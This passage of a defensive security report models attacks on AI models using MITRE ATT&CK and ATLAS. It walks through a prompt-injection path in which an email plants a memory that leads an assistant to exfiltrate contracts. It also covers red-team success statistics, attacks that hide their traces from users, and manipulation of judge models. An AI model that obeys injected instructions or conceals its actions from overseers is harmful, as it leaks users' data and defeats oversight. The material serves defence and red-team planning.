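Low counts could also mean that few people were trying. To tell these explanations apart, companies would have to publish the number of attempts as well as successes. Microsoft's search for requests that plant memories in assistants is useful because it counted attempts in email traffic, whether or not they worked. But the businesses behind those requests wanted better recommendations for themselves, so they are not a good guide to what thieves do.

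The rest of OWASP's list suggests that practitioners took some account of the incident record. They ranked the disclosure of sensitive information second, which broadly matches the incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Misinformation ranked only seventh, even though it is among the leading risks by number of incidents. Much of it involves no attacker, because a model can mislead its users on its own.

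The ranking is evidence of concern about attacks, not of how often they occur. In the dispute about stages, it is also evidence about only one kind of attack, prompt injection. ATT&CK now has two entries for it under an existing tactic, so prompt injection's place at the top of the list is not a reason to add either of the stages that ATT&CK lacks.

### Why the counts may be too low

An attack enters the public record only if the victim notices it, someone recognises that it involved a model, and someone publishes the details. If N attacks take place, the number on record will be about

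N × a × b × c

where a is the share of attacks that victims notice, b is the share of those in which someone recognises the model's part, and c is the share of those that anyone makes public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each share is one third. Only one attack in 27 would then be on record.

For a published exercise, all three shares are close to one, because the researchers know what they did and want to publicize it. The 29 exercises and 12 incidents in ATLAS are therefore very weak evidence of how many attacks on models are real. The same problem affects comparisons between techniques. Malware in a model file leaves code that a scanner can find, while poisoning a model may leave no trace except an occasional wrong answer. Part of the difference between their grades could come from a and b rather than from attackers' choices.

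Staging is especially likely to go unrecorded because much of it happens away from the victim's systems. Even when an attacker queries the target, a company that doesn't keep the inputs to its model cannot look back for signs of preparation once it suspects an attack. Login and network connection logs will show that a customer used the service, but not that the customer sent the same message forty times with one word changed.

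Attackers can also tamper with the evidence. ATLAS lists a technique, labelled Demonstrated, for altering a user's chat history. An intruder with the user's login tokens could use it to delete the messages that planted a false memory. MITRE also says that chat programs often fail to show an injected message in a conversation that is already open. The victim might then notice only that the assistant has started to behave oddly, and blame the model.

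MITRE invites companies to report attacks to a database for sharing AI incidents. These reports could raise c, the share that becomes public, and perhaps b, if they teach other companies what to look for. The database cannot help with attacks that nobody has noticed.

Because preparation can be hidden, the lack of recorded staging does not prove that it never happens. This is a weaker reason to think that staging is common, because a staged attack must eventually reach the victim, and the altered logos show that defenders can sometimes find the results in their logs. Malware may be the best place to look for more cases, since security companies keep large numbers of malicious files and can re-examine them years later. A long addition to a file that does nothing when the program runs, but sharply improves the file's score with one company's detector, would be fairly good evidence that someone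 had studied that detector first.

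## How red teams and defenders can model the missing stages

A company that runs an AI assistant has to decide what to test, record and restrict, whether or not MITRE adds more stages to ATT&CK. It can use ATT&CK, ATLAS and NIST's categories together without settling how many stages there are. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends a similar mixture to developers of the most advanced models. It argues that a catalogue of attackers' methods, a list of safety tasks for each phase of development and a list of an organisation's essential functions would each miss things that the others cover.

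### A procedure for drawing one attack

Most of the procedure below comes from the guidance on AI red teams that MITRE added to ATLAS in July 2026 and from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which explains how Microsoft's AI red team describes its attacks.

1. List every learned component, and everything that can write to its training data, its weights, the documents it looks up or its memory.
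2. State the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and put a limit on how much the attacker can do.
3. Draw one path from the attacker's first action to the harm. Use ATT&CK for steps on ordinary systems and ATLAS for steps that depend on how a model responds.
4. For each step, write down a sign that someone could observe, a control that could stop it and an action that would undo it.

The list in step 1 may include components that nobody in the company thinks of as AI, such as a spam filter that learns from users' reports. MITRE recommends drawing a diagram that also marks outside services, points where a person makes a decision, and places where someone could access the model during training or use.

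Step 2 needs a number as well as a description, as robustness claims do, because "can send email to the company" might mean one message or ten thousand.

For step 3, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise the team to pick a harm that would matter, given what the system can do and where the company uses it, and then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The same model needs different tests when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write stories.

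An empty cell in step 4 is a useful result, because it tells the team which step it would miss or could not undo.

Microsoft's red team maps its attacks to both matrices where it can, but none of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe needs both. Four begin with the ATLAS tactic for gaining access to a model. The fifth uses only ATT&CK techniques, because the team attacked a video-processing application through outdated video software and never had to mislead the model. None of the five includes AI Attack Staging. The access tactic adds little in some of the four. In one, which tests how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, access just means being able to type. Microsoft chose these cases from more than 80 operations to illustrate its lessons, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers use either stage.

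### An assistant that reads email

Suppose the company whose contracts an intruder stole in the first section now has an AI assistant. It reads employees' email, remembers useful facts between sessions, opens files on the company's server and sends replies. The list of what can change might look like this:

| Component | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|
| The assistant's language model | The supplier, and anyone whose text the supplier trains on |
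| The assistant's memory | The assistant, after reading anything, including email from outside |
| The documents it searches | Any employee who can save a file to a shared folder |
| Its standing instructions and list of tools | Two administrators |
| The company's spam filter | Employees who report messages, and indirectly anyone who sends one |

An outsider would need an administrator's login to change the assistant's instructions, but may be able to change its memory just by sending an email. The company therefore models an outsider who wants the contracts. This attacker has no account and doesn't know the assistant's instructions, but can subscribe to a similar assistant built on the same model. The company assumes the attacker can send about a hundred emails before anyone notices. It would need to model a separate path for an attacker who could also influence the supplier's training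 data.

| Step | Matrix and tactic | Sign | Control | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker tries out an email on a similar assistant | ATLAS: Resource Development | None that the company can see | Publish little about which model the assistant uses | Nothing to undo |
| The email arrives | ATT&CK: Initial Access | An entry in the mail log | Filter incoming mail | Delete every copy |
| The assistant follows an instruction in the email | ATT&CK: Execution | An action that the user's request doesn't explain | Block most tools while outside text is present | End the session |
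| The assistant saves the instruction | ATLAS: Persistence | A new memory that came from an outside email | Ask the user to approve such memories | Restore an earlier version of the memory |
| In a later session, the assistant gathers contracts | ATT&CK: Collection | File access unrelated to the user's task | Limit which files it can open | List the files it opened |
| The assistant emails the contracts to the attacker | ATT&CK: Exfiltration | Attachments going to a new address | Have a person approve outside messages | Warn the clients, since the company can't get the copies back |

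Only two of the six steps, the planted memory and the attacker's preparation, use ATLAS. ATT&CK has a tactic for the planted memory but no technique, as with the planted instructions in the OpenClaw attack. The preparation falls under Resource Development because this attacker practises on someone else's assistant, not the company's.

The table also shows why the company has to record the source of each memory. Weeks may pass between the email and the theft. An analyst who examines only the day of the theft will find an assistant sending out contracts, but no malicious message. If the source is recorded, the analyst can trace the instruction back to the email, then search for the same text in other employees' mailboxes.

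The most reliable place to stop this attack is near the end. If a person has to approve every message to an outside address, and reads each one before approving it, the contracts stay in the company even when every earlier control has failed.

### What one failed attempt is worth

Suppose the company's red team sends the assistant a test email with an injected instruction, and the assistant ignores it. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work, because the assistant may still follow the same instruction next time.

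Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and assume for now that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the others. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The red team has the opposite problem. It has seen n failures and wants to know how large p could still be. The usual answer is the 95% upper bound, which is the value of p that would produce n failures in a row only 5% of the time:

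(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Attempts by the red team, all failures | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of success in 100 emails, if p is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost certain |
| 10 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

One failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%. Even after 300 failures in a row, an attacker who sends a hundred emails could still be more likely than not to succeed. The true success rate may be far below the upper bound, but the test hasn't shown that. A team that wants stronger evidence will probably need to automate its attempts.

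### Attackers who learn between attempts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes indirect prompt injection tests on an agent that used a Claude model from October 2024. The five malicious tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to running a malicious program. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts.

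If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically every attack would have worked at least once in 25 attempts. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks worked almost every time while others almost never did, even when repeated. A red team should therefore report each attack separately. CAISI gives another reason, which is that stealing a user's files, even if it rarely works, may matter more than getting the agent to send a harmless email nearly every time.

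A human attacker is unlikely to send the same failed email a hundred times. The attacker will look at what happened and change the next one, so the attempts are no longer independent. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt works, p₂ the chance that the second works after the first has failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the attacker is learning, the later probabilities are higher, and a calculation based on p₁ alone underestimates the danger. Similarly, the upper bound from 300 failures applies only to the attacks the red team tried, and someone may still invent a better one.

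CAISI also worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks designed for the model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81%. The new attacks also succeeded in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems, so an attacker may need to know the model well but not the company that uses it.

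This is useful evidence for a separate staging column, since it shows how much an attacker can gain by fitting an attack to a particular model. But the testers were experts with free access to the model, and MITRE would probably classify their prompt writing under Resource Development.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public competition that gave attackers many more chances. CAISI, which helped to analyse the results, counts more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5%, a hundred independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. The competition also tested whether attackers could keep any trace of the attack out of the agent's final reply, so defenders can't rely on users to notice when an agent has done something wrong.

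Research on automated red teaming has the same weakness on a larger scale. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, conclude that tests with fixed, single-message attacks make defences look much stronger than they are. In one study they review, attackers who adapted to a range of recent defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero. Srivastava et al. also warn that a success rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, and suggest averaging over repeated runs, which accounts for the model's randomness but not for an attacker who adapts.

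A red team also has to recognise when an attack succeeds. Automated tests often use a second model to judge the target's answers. Srivastava and colleagues cite work in which changes to an answer's style, or deliberate manipulation, increased a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. In extreme cases the judge passed every harmful answer as safe. If a judge recognises only half of the real successes, 300 recorded failures put the upper bound on p near 2%, rather than the 1% they would give with a perfect judge. For an agent, the team can often check the result directly instead of using a judge. In the email example, the testers can check whether the dummy contract reached their outside mailbox.

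### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's gradients, and sometimes better. Calculated attacks take a lot of computation and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial services don't give. This suggests that a red team with little time should try simple methods before it builds a proxy model. The team should still consider proxies, especially if the product is a malware scanner that attackers can study at leisure.

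The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses across the system. In one operation, the team used prompt injection to learn about an application's internal functions, used a second injection to produce a script that called them, and ran the script to take users' private data. In ATT&CK's terms, the attack went through Discovery, Execution and Exfiltration. A team that tested only whether the model refuses harmful requests would have missed it.

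A model's abilities affect which tests are worth running. A small model that can't read a certain encoding won't follow instructions hidden in it, so testing for that is probably a waste of time. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak. A company that upgrades its assistant to a better model should therefore repeat its old tests, because the earlier results may no longer hold.

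Microsoft's red team uses an automated tool, PyRIT, to generate variations of an attack, send them in large numbers and score the replies. People still choose which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine. After the red team finds a weakness, the developers try to fix it and the red team attacks again. Several rounds are better than one because a fix can introduce a new weakness.

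These lessons come from one company's red team. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often each kind of attack succeeded, so their preference for simple methods is informed advice rather than a measured result.

Srivastava and colleagues describe a report from the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, which found that most red teams for generative AI concentrate on jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts and do little to model the attacker. This is narrower than conventional red teaming, which imitates particular attackers and works through several stages. If the report is right, many AI red teams would benefit from drawing an attack path, whichever matrix they use.

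### Replaying an attack with Caldera

MITRE's Caldera is a program that automatically carries out a chosen attacker's behaviour on a test network, so that defenders can see what they detect. In early 2023, MITRE released two additions to Caldera, Arsenal and Almanac, which provided ATLAS techniques and profiles of attackers who target AI systems. MITRE developed Arsenal with Microsoft, whose tool Counterfit lets researchers run various attacks on machine-learning models. Together, these tools let a team test the conventional and model-specific parts of an attack from one place.

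Work on language models came later. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v2* (2025), the plan for a MITRE project with industry, included structured playbooks for imitating attackers through ATLAS. By May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter had reported initial scenarios for prompt injection against a company's chatbot, with scripts that let a team choose which model to test. They said a public release of the code and new plugins for Caldera were still planned.

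A playbook works well for checking whether a fix still works after the supplier updates the model. But because it is a fixed set of attacks, it has the weakness that both CAISI and Srivastava and colleagues found in such tests. MITRE therefore recommends using automation to replay attacks and vary inputs, and people to adapt to the defences they meet. It also suggests turning confirmed failures into permanent tests.

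MITRE's advice on ending an exercise is particularly relevant to assistants with memory. The red team should remove any changed data and persistent instructions, as well as test accounts and software. Otherwise, the assistant in the example might keep trying to send contracts to the testers' mailbox after the exercise ends.

### Records, permissions and rollback

Defenders can use the measures below against attacks that change data, weights or memory, and against misuse of an agent. The first four also help them investigate an attack afterwards.

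| Measure | What it helps a company do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where data came from | Find every model that trained on a bad source | Poison from a source that everyone trusted |
| Signed model files | Notice that a file has changed since its maker signed it | A backdoor that was there before signing |
| Logs of queries | Spot series of nearly identical inputs and reconstruct an attack | Anything the attacker tried on another model |
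| Logs of memory writes | Trace a memory to the email or web page it came from | Entries that look routine, until someone has a reason to check them |
| Limits on an agent's permissions | Reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do | Misuse of the permissions it still needs |
| Rollback or retraining | Return to a state from before the attack | Attacks older than the oldest clean copy |

Retraining and rollback both require knowing what the attacker changed or when, so MITRE recommends that a company record the source of every memory update and keep a history with known good versions.

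OWASP's *Input threats* recommends that query logs record the user, the time, the inputs and outputs, and the system's behaviour. MITRE would add an agent's intermediate steps, including each tool it used and what data it opened. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends collecting these records in one place, since a company's agents may run on several platforms with different logging. The logs will contain private emails and documents, so the company has to protect the logs as carefully as the originals.

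Defenders who log an agent's activity still need rules to detect attacks in those logs. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before adjusting detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. Rules designed for people don't work well because an agent may do in seconds what would look suspicious if an employee did it. Pogorelec points out that the riskiest agents keep running while this data is collected, so they need strict permissions from the start.

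The same guidance rejects protecting data by telling the model what it may reveal, because an attacker who can override those instructions gets everything the model can reach. The company should instead filter documents by the requesting employee's permissions before the model sees them. The guidance also warns against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in one agent, as the assistant in the example does. The company could split the assistant's work between an agent that reads outside email and one that opens contracts. But if the two shared a memory, an instruction in an email could still reach the agent with the contracts.

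In an account of its own defences, Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic measures, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Probabilistic measures include marking outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request, and using a classifier to look for injected instructions. These measures lower p in the notation above. If they lower it from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 10% chance of success instead of 63%, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance.

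A deterministic measure works however many times the attacker tries. For example, Microsoft's Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Such measures are also less convenient. MITRE suggests requiring little or no approval for an agent's minor, repetitive work, and approval from several people when the consequences are serious.

### Planning for preparation that nobody can see

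None of these measures can directly reveal offline staging. At most, a query log may contain the queries an attacker sent before building a proxy, and MITRE recommends watching for query patterns typical of this preparation. It also recommends limiting how many queries each user can send. However, it warns that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts and that limits may not help against work on an offline model.

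A company can still make the preparation less useful by publishing less about its models and returning less detailed scores, so that a proxy is harder to build. MITRE also suggests combining several different models, the approach that caught the altered logos on phishing pages.

The red team can do more about this stage than the defenders can, because it can assume that the attacker has already prepared and do the same preparation itself. To allow this, the company would give its testers a copy of the model or unrestricted access to it, along with time to adapt their attacks before the exercise starts. A test that begins when the first email arrives omits this preparation and will probably make the company look safer than it is.

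### Missing entries in D3FEND

Defenders have much more published guidance on the ordinary steps of an attack than on the steps that go through a model. Version 20 of MITRE's ATT&CK Enterprise lists 703 detection strategies, almost as many as its 706 techniques and sub-techniques, along with 44 mitigations and 1,770 analytics, which are more specific than the strategies. The July 2026 ATLAS file has 37 mitigations, including the advice above on memory and permissions.

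D3FEND does not yet fill the gap. Its page on indirect prompt injection, which MITRE calls *Indirect*, listed no affected files, processes or network traffic in August 2026 or on 25 October. The page on making a model err lists none either. Until MITRE or its contributors complete these pages, defenders have to identify the traces themselves. For the email assistant, the obvious candidates are the text the model read, the tools it used and the memories it wrote.

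### Whether two matrices double the work

To security teams short of time, using MITRE's ATLAS matrix alongside ATT&CK looks like a lot of extra work. MITRE updates the two on different schedules. Most of their tactics overlap, and prompt injection now appears in both. They also aren't always consistent. For example, ATLAS kept the name Defense Evasion after ATT&CK had dropped it. A team that tried to cover every technique in both would spend much of its time on duplicates.

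The procedure above avoids most of this because the team classifies each step once, in whichever matrix describes it better. The amount of work depends on the number of steps in the path. For the email assistant, only two of six steps required ATLAS, and a company that trains its own models would probably need it for more. MITRE also publishes ATLAS data in formats that ATT&CK tools can read, and has adapted the ATT&CK Navigator, a web program for marking up the matrix, to display ATLAS.

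Someone still has to track updates to both ATT&CK and ATLAS. The two share most tactics, which keeps that manageable but limits how precisely ATLAS can describe attacks on models. Ee and colleagues wanted MITRE to restructure the ATLAS tactics around AI, for instance by adding one for compromising a training pipeline. Poisoning would then have a clearer place, but fewer steps would line up with ATT&CK's columns, making it harder to draw a single path through both matrices.
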